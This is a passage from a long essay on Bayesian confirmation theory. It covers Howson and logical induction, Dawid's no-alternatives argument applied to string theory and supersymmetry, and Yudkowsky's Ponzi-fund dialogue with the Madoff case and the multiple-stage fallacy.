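Howson thinks the whole approach is a mistake. His technical objection, which he takes from Eells, is that Garber's reasoner must be certain of every simple logical truth she can express in the calculator's language, but may doubt another statement that is equally a logical truth if someone has entered it as a single unit. Her bets are coherent only if the internal structure of the statements is ignored. He makes the same objection to Hartmann and Fitelson. If a scientist's background knowledge already settles what counts as a good explanation, it also settles whether H is one, so she can't coherently be unsure.

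He also finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm physics. Kurt Gödel showed how to translate statements about what follows from what into statements about whole numbers, so on Garber's account a fact about numbers made it more likely that gravity bends space.

But his main objection is historical. Einstein called Mercury's orbit an important confirmation of his theory, and physicists have agreed ever since. Garber has to say that L was the real evidence and that they misidentified it. Howson calls this a non sequitur. Discovering L probably did raise confidence in the theory, but a drug could do that too, and nobody would call the drug evidence.

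In Howson's alternative, as in the *objective Bayesianism* of the physicists Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, a probability measures how plausible one statement is given another, not anybody's actual degree of belief. How probable H makes E then doesn't depend on whether anyone knows E. General relativity predicted 43 seconds, and the observed figure was 45 with a margin of 5, so the probability of E given the theory is about 1. Newton's theory predicted no extra movement, which differs from the observed figure by nine times the margin, so the probability of E given Newton is tiny. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous, and Mercury's orbit strongly confirms general relativity without any logical learning.

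The ratio isn't enough on its own. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times and then proposes that the coin would land exactly as it did and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. The first half makes the result certain, so the ratio in favour of this hypothesis is enormous, but nobody should believe it. Howson therefore needs general relativity to have had a reasonable prior. He argues that it did, because it was simple and unified and used no special assumption to get Mercury right. He doesn't need an exact figure, because with a ratio of a million, even a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives a posterior of 99.9 percent.

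*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also denies that Bayesians ever had a real problem, but it cautions that people who fit a theory to data can overestimate how probable the theory makes the data. It holds that Einstein derived general relativity partly from the Mercury data, whereas Howson says that Einstein did not use Mercury to construct the theory. The 1913 manuscript suggests something in between. Einstein had known for years that a good theory ought to give 43 seconds, but general relativity contained no quantity he could adjust to get that figure, and his palpitations are hard to explain if he already knew the theory would give it.

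Howson's answer to the static problem is good, and he is right that Mercury's orbit is evidence for general relativity and that people found this out through the derivation. But a physicist on 17 November might have read Einstein's latest equations without having done the calculation. On Howson's account, the equations already make E certain, so the evidence already strongly favours the theory, but she has no way of knowing that. If someone offers her a bet on the theory, she needs some credence to act on, and it would be foolish to act as if she had seen a derivation that doesn't exist yet. Howson replies that logical omniscience is no worse here than in deductive logic, where being rational means being convinced by a proof once somebody shows it to you. That tells her what to think on the 18th, when she can see the derivation, but not how confident to be on the 17th.

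The complaint about arithmetic is much less convincing when we consider smaller examples. If a doctor finds an addition error in a drug trial's results, she has learned a fact about numbers, and it may change her mind about the drug.

### A market in unproved theorems

Howson grants that every Bayesian must eventually say something about uncertainty in mathematics. Mathematicians sometimes discuss how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true, given that it holds in a huge number of cases. It isn't obvious what could make such credences reasonable. The Dutch book argument seems to rule them out, since a bookmaker can force a sure loss on a person whose credence in a theorem is below 1.

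However, the bookmaker can plan to take her money only if he knows that the theorem is true, and he may be no better at mathematics than she is. In *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues built on this idea by imagining a stock market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price can serve as a credence. Each day a theorem-prover adds newly proved statements to a list, and the market sets new prices.

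The traders are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell by looking at the prices so far. The time they take may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as its square or cube. Before anyone knows which statements are true, a trader's shares have a possible value for each way of calling the statements true or false that agrees with the list and with elementary logic. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all these valuations, its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit as the days go on. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market.

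For example, suppose that each day the market prices a statement that some far-off digit of π, not yet calculated by anyone, is a 7. If the prices stay at 20 cents but only a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, a simple trader can grow rich by selling a share every day. A market that meets the criterion must therefore bring these prices to about 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits better.

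Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds a few more traders from a list of all possible ones, limits each to a budget so that none can run up debts, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined orders would make almost no profit, however the statements turn out. Such prices always exist, because the traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. If together they would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, at some price in between they would do neither. If they would still buy at a dollar, the algorithm can set the price at a dollar, and they can't make a profit.

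The price of each statement eventually settles, and the final prices obey the rules of probability. Provable statements end at a dollar, refutable ones at nothing, and those that can be neither proved nor refuted somewhere in between. If a fast program produces an endless series of theorems, the market also comes to price each new one near a dollar when it appears, even if its proof is far too long to find by then. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy checking the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often saw that a formula was true long before anyone could prove it. After enough of these conjectures have turned out to be right, Hardy should start believing new ones on the day he hears them.

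Nobody could use the algorithm in practice. It finds its prices by brute force, considering the different ways in which the statements might be true or false, and 100 unrelated statements already allow about a million trillion trillion combinations. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so they put no limit on how wrong a price may be on any given day. And the criterion doesn't determine what odds Einstein should give on general relativity. It does provide a standard that a reasoner can meet while being uncertain about mathematics. Garber's pocket calculator also supplied such a standard, but only by hiding the mathematics from view.

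### Derivations that count against a theory

A defender of the strong claim, that an argument is never a reason to change one's confidence in a matter of fact, can say that all the support for general relativity here came from astronomers' observations of Mercury. Howson and Norton would agree. But a physicist who learned of the derivation between 17 and 19 November, and trusted it, should still have changed his confidence in the theory. The defender may reply that the argument only revealed what the observations had supported all along. That reply applies to an ideal reasoner, who would never have needed the argument. Everyone else has to revise their confidence when they learn what the theory implies, provided that they trust the derivation.

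Working out what a theory implies can also count against it. When Adams corrected Laplace's mathematics in 1853, the moon's motion went from a success for Newton's theory to a problem for it, without any new observations of the moon. A calculation also counted against Einstein's draft theory. He kept working on the theory for two years after he and Besso got the figure of 18 seconds in 1913. But when he wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld in late November 1915 to explain why he had given it up, he listed the 18 seconds among his reasons.

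## Can a theory gain support before its predictions are tested?

When Einstein worked out what general relativity implied about Mercury's orbit, astronomers had already measured it. String theorists have no such measurement to test their theory against. They describe elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, in the hope of explaining gravity and the other forces with a single theory, but its characteristic effects should appear only at energies far higher than any present experiment can reach. Many of them still trust the theory. Rovelli reports in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that Joseph Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5 percent.

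The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory they can't yet test, though not reasons as strong as that figure suggests. He calls this support *non-empirical confirmation*, which means confirmation by facts the theory does not predict. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid 2017) describes three arguments that physicists use. The *no alternatives argument* is that people have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and haven't found one. The *meta-inductive argument* is that similar theories in the same field have tended to pass their tests. The argument from *unexpected explanations* is that a theory developed to solve one problem has turned out to solve others too.

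Dawid thinks all these arguments work by supporting the same claim, that few possible theories fit what scientists already know. If there are few rivals to find, scientists will probably fail to find one, and if the theories in a field usually have few rivals, more of them should succeed. Having few possible theories would also make unexpected explanations more likely. Suppose physicists face ten problems. If hundreds of theories could each solve one of them, physicists would have no reason to expect a theory designed for one problem to solve another. But if only two possible theories together solve all ten, they must solve at least five each on average.

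He does not extend this defence to beauty. A physicist who trusts a theory because it is elegant has considered only the theory itself, and still needs evidence from the world that elegant theories tend to succeed. Norton made much the same complaint about Einstein's later work.

### The No Alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search for rivals can raise a theory's probability. Their model has four variables:

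- T: the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y: the number of rivals that meet scientists' theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
- F: scientists have not found any such rival.
- D: the difficulty of finding one, which includes the limits of the scientists' cleverness, mathematics and equipment.

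They use empirical adequacy instead of truth because anyone can invent endless theories that make the same predictions as a given one, for instance by adding a quantity that has no effect. In their model these all count as one theory, as do versions that differ only in the value of some number, such as the mass of a particle.

They make five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals exist, the fact that nobody has found one gives us no further reason to believe or doubt the theory.
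2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
3. At any given difficulty, having more rivals never makes a failed search more likely. For any given number of rivals, a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more rivals never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. There are two possible numbers of rivals, both with some probability, such that the smaller number makes adequacy more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes a failed search more likely.

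Let y(k) be the probability that there are exactly k rivals. Let t(k) be the probability that the theory is adequate if there are k rivals, and f(k) the probability that scientists find none of them, averaged over the possible levels of difficulty. Then:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = Σ y(i) × y(k) × (t(i) − t(k)) × (f(i) − f(k))

The sum runs over every pair of numbers in which i is smaller than k. By the third and fourth assumptions, neither bracket is negative for any pair, and by the fifth, both are positive for at least one pair. The sum is therefore positive, so T and F are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. This means that P(T | F) is greater than P(T).

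Suppose, using invented figures, that a theory is equally likely to have few rivals or many. Scientists would fail to find a rival 90 percent of the time if there were few and 50 percent of the time if there were many. The theory has a 60 percent chance of being adequate if it has few rivals and a 10 percent chance if it has many, so its probability before the search is the average, 35 percent. A failed search raises the probability that there are few rivals from 50 percent to 0.45/0.70, or about 64 percent. The theory's probability then rises to 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 42 percent. Finding a rival would have lowered it to about 18 percent.

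The rise from 35 to 42 percent is modest. No failed search could raise the probability above 60 percent in this example, because a theory with few rivals may still be wrong. Van Basshuysen, a critic of the theorem, notes that courts normally need more than a failure to find another suspect before they convict someone. A juror could agree that such a failure makes the defendant's guilt more likely and still vote to acquit.

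Dawid and colleagues also proved a version of their result that allows for infinitely many rivals. Someone who is certain that there are infinitely many can ignore a failed search for rivals, but Dawid and colleagues think a fair-minded sceptic would not be certain of that.

### Few rivals or a hard problem?

Scientists can also fail to find a rival because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, and point out that a failed search may support it more than it supports the theory. We can see how by dividing the earlier example into easy and hard problems, which are equally likely. The table gives the probability that scientists find no rival:

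| | Few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 85% | 10% |
| Hard problem | 95% | 90% |

The averages are still 90 and 50 percent, so a failed search raises the theory's probability from 35 to 42 percent, as before. But it also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 66 percent. The failed search would raise the theory's probability only to about 36 percent if physicists already knew that the problem was hard, and to 55 percent if they knew it was easy.

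String theorists are working on one of the hardest problems in physics, so their failure to find a rival theory gives string theory much less support. The number of people who have looked also matters. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), which assesses Dawid's arguments from the standpoint of research on quantum gravity, favours developing many competing theories and holds that unexpected explanations support a theory more strongly when scientists do this. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, likewise says that his account is a reason to pursue rival research programmes rather than suppress them. If physicists stopped looking for alternatives because they had found none, their continued failure to find any would give string theory very little support.

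The assumption that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of rival theories is doubtful, since a problem may be hard because few theories could solve it. Herzberg showed in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) that a more general version of the theorem does not need this assumption. His result removes a technical objection, but we still have to judge how hard the problem is to know how much a failed search for rivals should change our minds.

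### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, accepts the mathematics but objects to the fourth and fifth assumptions. He asks why a theory should be more probable if it has a hundred rivals than if it has a million. Dawid and colleagues reason that scientists can't reliably pick out the right theory, so they are more likely to have it if there are fewer wrong ones to pick. Van Basshuysen answers that scientists don't pick theories at random. They hold a theory because they have reasons to believe it, and it would be strange to give the same probability to theories they know nothing about. If we say instead that a theory is more likely to be right because scientists chose it, we are already relying on non-empirical evidence, which the theorem was supposed to justify.

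Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ten theories each have a probability of 10 percent. Five of them imply a background hypothesis, which therefore has a probability of 50 percent. Scientists then rule out one of these five, which makes the background hypothesis less probable. Van Basshuysen argues that this should lower the probability of the four remaining theories that imply it. He calculates that each ends up slightly below 10 percent, even though it has fewer rivals.

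This calculation counts the same evidence twice. After scientists rule out one theory, Bayes' theorem gives each of the other nine a probability of about 11 percent. Four of those nine imply the background hypothesis, so its probability falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent. This fall results from ruling out the one theory, which the 11 percent figures already take into account, so it gives no extra reason to doubt the other four.

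His more general objection is better. Dawid says that anyone who trusts a well-tested theory's next prediction must also assume that the theory has few rivals, because unknown theories that fit the same data could predict something else. But infinitely many rivals like the grue hypothesis fit our observations of emeralds, and we still expect the next emerald to be green because we think those rivals are very improbable, even taken together. Whether we should trust a prediction depends on the rivals' total probability, and their number is a guide to this only if we have some reason to think each is about as plausible as the theory we have.

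The fourth assumption can also fail because physicists count a theory as a rival only if it meets certain requirements. Stricter requirements leave fewer rivals, but any requirement may be mistaken, so a theory can have few rivals because its supporters chose the wrong requirements. Rovelli, a physicist who works on a different theory of gravity called loop quantum gravity, says that its supporters also regard it as "the only game in town", because their starting assumptions differ from those of string theorists. If the two theories are incompatible, at least one is wrong, and its supporters have failed to find an alternative to it.

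### How much support is it?

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the theorem is not enough for Dawid's purposes because the support it guarantees may be negligible. Suppose someone in the earlier example thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the theory has few rivals. Her credence in the theory starts at 10.5 percent, and the failed search for rivals raises it only to 10.9 percent. This is confirmation in the Bayesian sense, but it gives her no practical reason to treat the theory differently.

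*Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (Dawid 2021) attributes to Menon the view that the argument can be significant only if somebody adjusts the priors in an implausible way. Dawid replies that the priors it needs are reasonable in a successful field of research. The meta-inductive argument is meant to support such priors with the field's record. Suppose the same person learns that physicists have tested four earlier theories in the field, all of which also had no known rivals, and that three of them passed. Each had a 60 percent chance of passing if theories in this field usually have few rivals, and a 10 percent chance if they usually have many. The record is then 96 times as likely if rivals are usually few as it is if they are usually many. It raises her credence that there are few rivals from 1 percent to 49 percent, and her credence in the untested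 theory from 10.5 to 35 percent. The failed search for rivals now raises her credence in the theory further, to 42 percent.

The two arguments therefore work much better together. If scientists were merely not clever enough to find the right theories, their record of success would be hard to explain. The no alternatives argument gives some indication of which earlier theories to include in that record. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), which discusses the hypothesis that the early universe expanded extremely quickly, repeats Dawid's advice to rely on at least two of the arguments at once.

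But the example assumed that the new theory was like the four old ones. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) finds it awkward to treat general relativity and the standard model, physicists' well-tested theory of elementary particles, as the earlier successes that justify trust in string theory. Dawid admits that the comparison is tricky, because string theory is much harder and physicists don't fully understand it. He relies on the unexpected explanations to show that they understand it well enough. Yet he also concedes that a theory may explain several problems only because the problems share a deeper connection unrelated to that theory. It seems that a reasonable physicist could accept all three arguments and remain quite doubtful about string theory.

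### An unfortunate word

Rovelli agrees that scientists have always relied on such reasons. Johannes Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before its predictions were better than Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone had measured the bending of starlight. But Rovelli objects to calling the result "confirmation". In the Bayesian sense, he says, seeing a Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus confirms that most Londoners are Chinese. He complains that some string theorists were happy to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation in this weak sense, although it has none in the ordinary sense.

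Dawid accepts that the word "confirmation" can mislead, and says that readers who dislike it may use "assessment" instead. He says that non-empirical confirmation has never been conclusive in any field of science, and that only experiments are likely to settle the matter in physics. In later papers he replaces "non-empirical" with "meta-empirical".

Rovelli also worries that a scale of probabilities obscures the difference between theories people can rely on and theories they are still exploring. People trust their lives to Newtonian mechanics every day, and no sensible person would do this with string theory. But a scale can show that difference, since 42 percent is far below the confidence we need in a bridge. His better reason for caution is that people become attached to their theories and collect arguments for them. He thinks medicine improved so much because doctors stopped trusting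 such arguments and counted how many patients recovered. A scientist who knows she is prone to this attachment should probably give less weight to arguments for her own theory, but she needn't ignore them.

### The Higgs mechanism

The Higgs mechanism is the best example of a theory that physicists rightly trusted before it was tested. In this theory, elementary particles acquire mass from a field that fills all of space. Physicists had strong evidence for the standard model, but its equations seemed to work only if the particles had no mass of their own. From the 1980s, most believed that only some kind of Higgs field could solve this problem while keeping the model's other successes. In 2012, experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, found the particle associated with the field.

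Dawid and colleagues point out that physicists applied the argument to a general principle rather than to a detailed model. The physicists did not claim to know whether there was one Higgs field or several, or whether the particle had smaller parts. This made their argument much safer, because only a theory without any Higgs field would count as a rival. They also had more support than a failed search for rivals, since they had built the mechanism into a theory that had already passed many tests.

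One success can't establish that such reasoning is generally reliable, especially one chosen as an example because it succeeded. In the early 1980s many physicists also expected to see protons decay, as predicted by *grand unified theories*, which treat three of the fundamental forces as aspects of a single force. In 1983 an experiment in the United States reported no decays, and physicists lost much of their enthusiasm. They later realised that they had been too confident about how soon a proton should decay, and the theories survived. It isn't obvious whether this was a failure of the theories, of the physicists' reasoning about them, or of neither.

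### Supersymmetry

Supersymmetry, a harder case, is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner whose spin, a quantum property, differs by half a unit. Nobody has seen these partners, so if they exist they must be heavier than the particles we know. From the late 1980s, many particle physicists expected *low-energy supersymmetry*, the version of the hypothesis in which the partners are only moderately heavier. They thought a powerful enough accelerator would find the partners, but the Large Hadron Collider hasn't found any.

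Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, calculated how much this should have changed physicists' minds. They imagined several physicists with different attitudes to untested theories:

| | Credence before the collider's results | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 69% | 54% |
| Neutral, but doubtful about naturalness | 63% | 54% |
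| Pessimist | 22% | 19% |

*Naturalness* is the principle that a theory should not depend on extremely precise adjustment of its numbers. The non-empirical arguments affect these credences only through the priors. The optimist and the neutral physicist both start at 2.5 percent because they think about one in forty equally promising theories succeeds. They then raise their prior to 10 percent because supersymmetry has an appealing mathematical structure, follows from string theory and could explain the dark matter that seems to hold galaxies together. The pessimist considers the same points and sets a prior of 5 percent.

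Most of the remaining support comes from observations that physicists already had. If we calculate how the strengths of three forces change with energy, they come very close to meeting at a single value. Dawid and Wells give this a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if neither supersymmetry nor grand unification is true, and treat it as expected if both are. The possibility of another explanation that nobody has thought of weakens this otherwise strong support. The optimist gives that possibility a probability of 1.25 percent, the neutral physicist 2.5 percent and the pessimist 5 percent. These probabilities are all much larger than 1 in 1,000, so it hardly matters how improbable the coincidence would be without such an explanation.

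Dorling's astronomers had to make a similar guess about unknown rivals to Newton's theory. Here the optimist and the neutral physicist start with the same credence in supersymmetry and differ only in how much they allow for other explanations of the evidence. That difference alone puts them 13 points apart before the collider's results.

The credences then fall surprisingly little, for two reasons. Dawid and Wells assume a 50 percent chance that the collider would find no partners even if low-energy supersymmetry was true, because many of the partners are too heavy in some versions. They also count the mass of the Higgs particle in favour of supersymmetry. Experimenters found that it was below 150 billion electronvolts, which in the model is 90 percent likely under supersymmetry but only 30 percent likely under the standard model without grand unification. The combined probability of the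 collider's two results is therefore 45 percent under supersymmetry and 30 percent under the standard model alone, which slightly favours supersymmetry. The credences fell mainly because the surviving versions no longer did much to satisfy naturalness, and because grand unification without supersymmetry could account for the results somewhat better.

The 50 percent is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the neutral physicist had thought there was only a 10 percent chance of finding no partners if supersymmetry were true, she would have ended with a credence of about 19 percent instead of 54. Physicists who had been telling people to expect partners at the collider seem to have held an estimate closer to 10 percent than to 50. The model therefore shows that someone could reasonably have stayed fairly confident, but not that those physicists could.

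Rovelli argues that the failure to find partners should also dramatically lower confidence in string theory. If finding them would have raised that confidence, failing to find them should certainly lower it. But as Dawid and Wells explain, string theory implies supersymmetry without seeming to favour light partners over heavy ones. If so, string theorists had little reason to expect partners at the collider, and the failure to find them should lower confidence in string theory only slightly. It should do more to lower trust in the judgement of string theorists who predicted them.

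### Which past successes count?

Many physicists expected light partners because of naturalness. The energy that sets the masses of the Higgs and similar particles is about 10 million billion times lower than the energy at which quantum effects of gravity should become important. In the standard model, the two energies seem to stay this far apart only if enormous quantities cancel almost exactly. Light partners would make most of that cancellation automatic.

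A follower of Dawid might defend this reasoning by pointing to its record. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, replies that physicists have used "naturalness" to mean different things. In one sense, a small number is natural if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetrical. The electron's small mass is natural in this sense because a symmetry keeps it small. Physicists used this kind of argument to estimate the charm quark's mass before they found the particle. In the quantitative sense, physicists calculate how finely tuned a theory is and reject it if the result passes some threshold. That result depends on which quantities they treat as fundamental and how probable they think different values of those quantities are, and nobody has observed other universes to check those probabilities.

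Profumo concludes that the past successes support the arguments from symmetry but not the numerical thresholds. He also argues that physicists had trusted naturalness more than their reasons justified. His evidence is that some of them spoke of a crisis when the collider found no new particles, instead of simply revising their expectations.

This is a general difficulty for the meta-inductive argument. The charm quark can count in the principle's favour if the principle is described broadly enough, but a narrow description may leave no earlier cases at all. A doctor generalising from a trial also has to decide which patients are similar, but she may have thousands of them and knows something about what makes patients alike. Physicists have a handful of fundamental theories and disagree about which ones resemble string theory.

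### Is this support empirical after all?

An empiricist like Norton, who traces all support back to experience, can accept Dawid's arguments and say that the support they provide is empirical. That support rests on the observation that physicists had looked for rival theories and found none, and on ordinary experimental tests of the earlier theories. In the example with four earlier theories, those tests accounted for most of the rise from 10.5 to 42 percent.

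Dawid would accept most of this. He calls the support non-empirical only because string theory does not predict whether physicists will think of an alternative. He requires the evidence to consist of observations about the world beyond scientists and their theories, though that is a little odd as a description of a failed search for theories. He also says that non-empirical confirmation can be significant only if experiments have confirmed something else in the field, and that we have to learn from experience how far to trust it.

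Whether to call this support empirical is mostly a question of terminology. Dawid counts evidence as empirical if the theory predicts it, while Norton counts it as empirical if it comes from experience. A failed search for alternative theories can therefore be empirical in Norton's sense but not in Dawid's. Dawid's later term, "meta-empirical", is less likely to cause confusion. Whatever the support is called, physicists still have to judge how hard the problem is, which earlier theories to compare with the new one, and how likely it is that the right theory is one nobody has thought of.

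On the empiricist's reading, Dawid has not found a way to learn about the world by pure reasoning, so BonJour and Brown can't use his arguments against Norton. But this reading doesn't support the view that string theorists shouldn't change their credences until their theory is tested. If someone published a simpler theory that met all the same requirements and fit everything physicists have observed, string theorists would have a good reason to be less confident in their own theory, even though nobody had done a new experiment.

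## When should a simple extrapolation be trusted over a longer argument?

An investor can have years of results without knowing what produced them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), imagines a fund whose investors have always got back 144 percent of their money after two years. Its spokesman urges the public to trust that record. His critic, the Epistemologist, suspects a *Ponzi scheme*, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The spokesman replies that this is an elaborate theory about the manager's hidden motives and accounts, whereas anyone can see the payments.

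The Epistemologist answers that they are both relying on theory. People have observed that past investors got 144 percent, but nobody has observed that the next ones will, or that they will if the past ones did. To make his prediction, the spokesman has to assume that the manager is honest, and nobody has observed the manager's honesty any more than his dishonesty.

Hume made much the same point about bread, but Yudkowsky still thinks prediction is possible. He thinks people should compare the two explanations using everything else they know, including how often people earn 20 percent every year and how often they fake it.

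A Scientist in the dialogue still feels that expecting more of the same is the more empirical choice. The Epistemologist asks whether the Scientist expects the fund to go on paying after a nuclear war. The Scientist doesn't, so he proposes to generalise only within the circumstances in which people have seen the fund pay. But deciding which circumstances matter requires a theory. The Epistemologist can follow the same rule and say that all the payments came while the manager was attracting money, and that they will stop when the manager decides to take it.

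Yudkowsky allows that simple extrapolation is sometimes best. Physicists have got the same figure for the electron's mass for a century, and they should expect to get it again next year. Nothing else we know suggests a different figure, and as far as anyone knows, an electron has no parts that could be changing out of sight, whereas a fund has a manager and a set of accounts that could be.

### What the record is worth

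Suppose that for every honest fund that promises 20 percent a year, there are 20 fraudulent ones. An honest fund that could earn such returns would almost certainly repay its first investors. A fraudulent fund would almost certainly repay them too, because satisfied investors attract more. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and after the first payments the odds that the fund is honest are still about 1 to 20.

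If a fraudulent fund has an even chance of collapsing in the next two years and losing everything, the investor's chance of getting paid is about 52 percent. The fund promises her 144 dollars for every 100 she puts in, so she should expect to get back about 75. To break even, she would need at least a 69 percent chance of getting paid.

A longer record can be stronger evidence of honesty, but the investor can't tell whether it is until she has estimated how likely honest and fraudulent funds are to produce it. If frauds of this kind had an even chance of collapsing in every two-year period, only 1 in 32 would last ten years. If every honest fund paid steadily for that long, ten years of payments would raise the odds of honesty from 1:20 to 32:20, a probability of 62 percent. But real investments have bad years. If only one honest fund in a hundred went ten years without one, the unbroken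 record would be about three times as likely from a fraud, and the odds of honesty would fall to about 1:60.

### Easier to refute, but no likelier

The spokesman also complains that his critic's theory is unfalsifiable. He says the fund will pay in two years, while his critic says only that it might not. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks will always land heads. A single toss has an even chance of refuting the always-heads claim, and no toss can refute the claim that the coin is fair. But the fact that the always-heads claim is easier to refute is no reason to assume that every coin we find has two heads.

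Suppose one coin in 10,000 has two heads, and you flip a coin picked at random. Each time it lands heads, the odds that it has two heads double. After ten heads in a row the probability is about 9 percent, and after fourteen it is 62 percent. A theory that makes risky predictions likewise gains support quickly if they come true, but it doesn't start out more probable for having made them. Popper accepted that adding claims to a theory can't make it more probable. He wanted scientists to look for theories that make many claims, knowing that such theories are improbable.

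The complaint is also unfair to the critic, because another payment isn't the only possible test. If the fund is a fraud, it does not own the investments it reports, and somebody could check whether it owns them.

### Madoff's returns

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme worth billions of dollars until he confessed in December 2008. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), presented to a Senate committee by the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, explained how the agency's staff had missed the fraud. The SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992. The most detailed listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns. According to *Time* magazine, Harry Markopolos, who worked for another investment firm, wrote that complaint.

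SEC examiners also came across emails in which employees of another firm reasoned about Madoff from public information. He claimed to trade enormous numbers of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Too few options changed hands on exchanges for him to have traded them there, and the employees thought it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side of private trades. They concluded that he was misrepresenting his trading, although none of them had seen his accounts.

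The payments gave the opposite impression. In 1992 the SEC investigated an associate of Madoff's who had placed all his customers' money with him, and made sure those customers got their money back. Kotz says the staff seem not to have considered that Madoff could have taken the money from other clients.

The staff could have resolved the conflict between the record and the argument by asking an independent organisation whether Madoff's trades had taken place, but in two investigations and three examinations they never properly did. One team drafted a letter requesting the data but didn't send it, because reviewing the answer would have taken too long. An official in another team asked a financial institution that Madoff said he used. It replied that there had been no activity in his account for the period, and the official took no further action. When an extrapolation and an argument disagree,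 the argument is most useful for identifying an observation that would settle the matter.

People remember Madoff because his critics were right, so we can't use his case to estimate how often such suspicions are wrong. But it does show that a long argument can deserve more trust than an extrapolation from years of payments.

### Does anyone argue like the spokesman?

Some readers of the dialogue thought Yudkowsky had picked an easy opponent. One reviewer had looked for people who argued like the spokesman in 2024 and found none. Another replied that people do it whenever they call a risk "hypothetical" to end a discussion, and that Yudkowsky had exaggerated the spokesman on purpose to show that this style of argument proves too much. The reviewers also disagreed about a recent essay on AI, the subject Yudkowsky had in mind. The sceptical reviewer pointed out that the essay derived predictions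 from a theory and compared them with observations, which the spokesman refuses to do.

The criticism seems fair. A sensible empiricist would look up what had happened to other funds that made similar promises, and could reject this one without any theory of the manager's psychology. The dialogue refutes only the rule that we should by default trust the simplest extrapolation from the nearest data.

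Yudkowsky's Epistemologist says there must be an "Art" of knowing when to trust simpler reasoning, but explains only what it isn't and offers no new rule. The character advises people to go back to arguing about how the world works. That is good advice, but there are also some general reasons to trust or distrust a long argument, most of which involve simple arithmetic.

### Multiplying the steps

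If an argument has five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With ten steps it falls to 35 percent, and with twenty to 12 percent. This is the best general reason to prefer short arguments. But a single step with a 50 percent chance of being right is less reliable than five at 90 percent, and the spokesman's prediction depends on a single step that is much less likely to be right than that.

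The figure of 59 percent assumes that each step has a 90 percent chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, but people often estimate each step separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a theorem, first proved by Patrick Suppes, that the chance that a valid argument's conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false. So if five premises each have a 10 percent chance of being false, the conclusion has at least a 50 percent chance of being true, however the premises are related. If the premises are either all true or all false, the chance that they are all true is 90 percent.

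Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this arithmetic the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his description and replies to it. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, Trump's overall chance is less than 2 percent. But a candidate who has passed the first few stages must be more popular than the forecaster thought, and so is more likely to pass the rest. If the chances are 50, 70 and 80 percent for the first three stages and 90 percent for each of the others, his overall chance is about 20 percent. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success doesn't change their minds as much as seeing one.

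People also dislike giving extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90 percent. If the sceptic divides it into 24 parts and gives each a cautious-looking 95 percent, the product is 29 percent. For the product to be 90 percent, each part would need a probability of about 99.6 percent, which few people would think to give.

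Another mistake is to treat a step as necessary when the argument can succeed without it. Suppose a conclusion needs one premise with a probability of 90 percent and either of two others with probabilities of 80 percent each. Adding up the doubts about all three premises would guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 50 percent. But the argument fails only if the first premise is false or both of the others are, so a refinement of Suppes's theorem guarantees the conclusion at least 70 percent. The opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make, is to overestimate a conclusion's probability by counting many routes to it. Someone who lists ten independent ways for a thing to happen and gives each a 10 percent chance implies that it is 65 percent likely. The 10 percent figures may only reflect a reluctance to give estimates as low as 1 percent.

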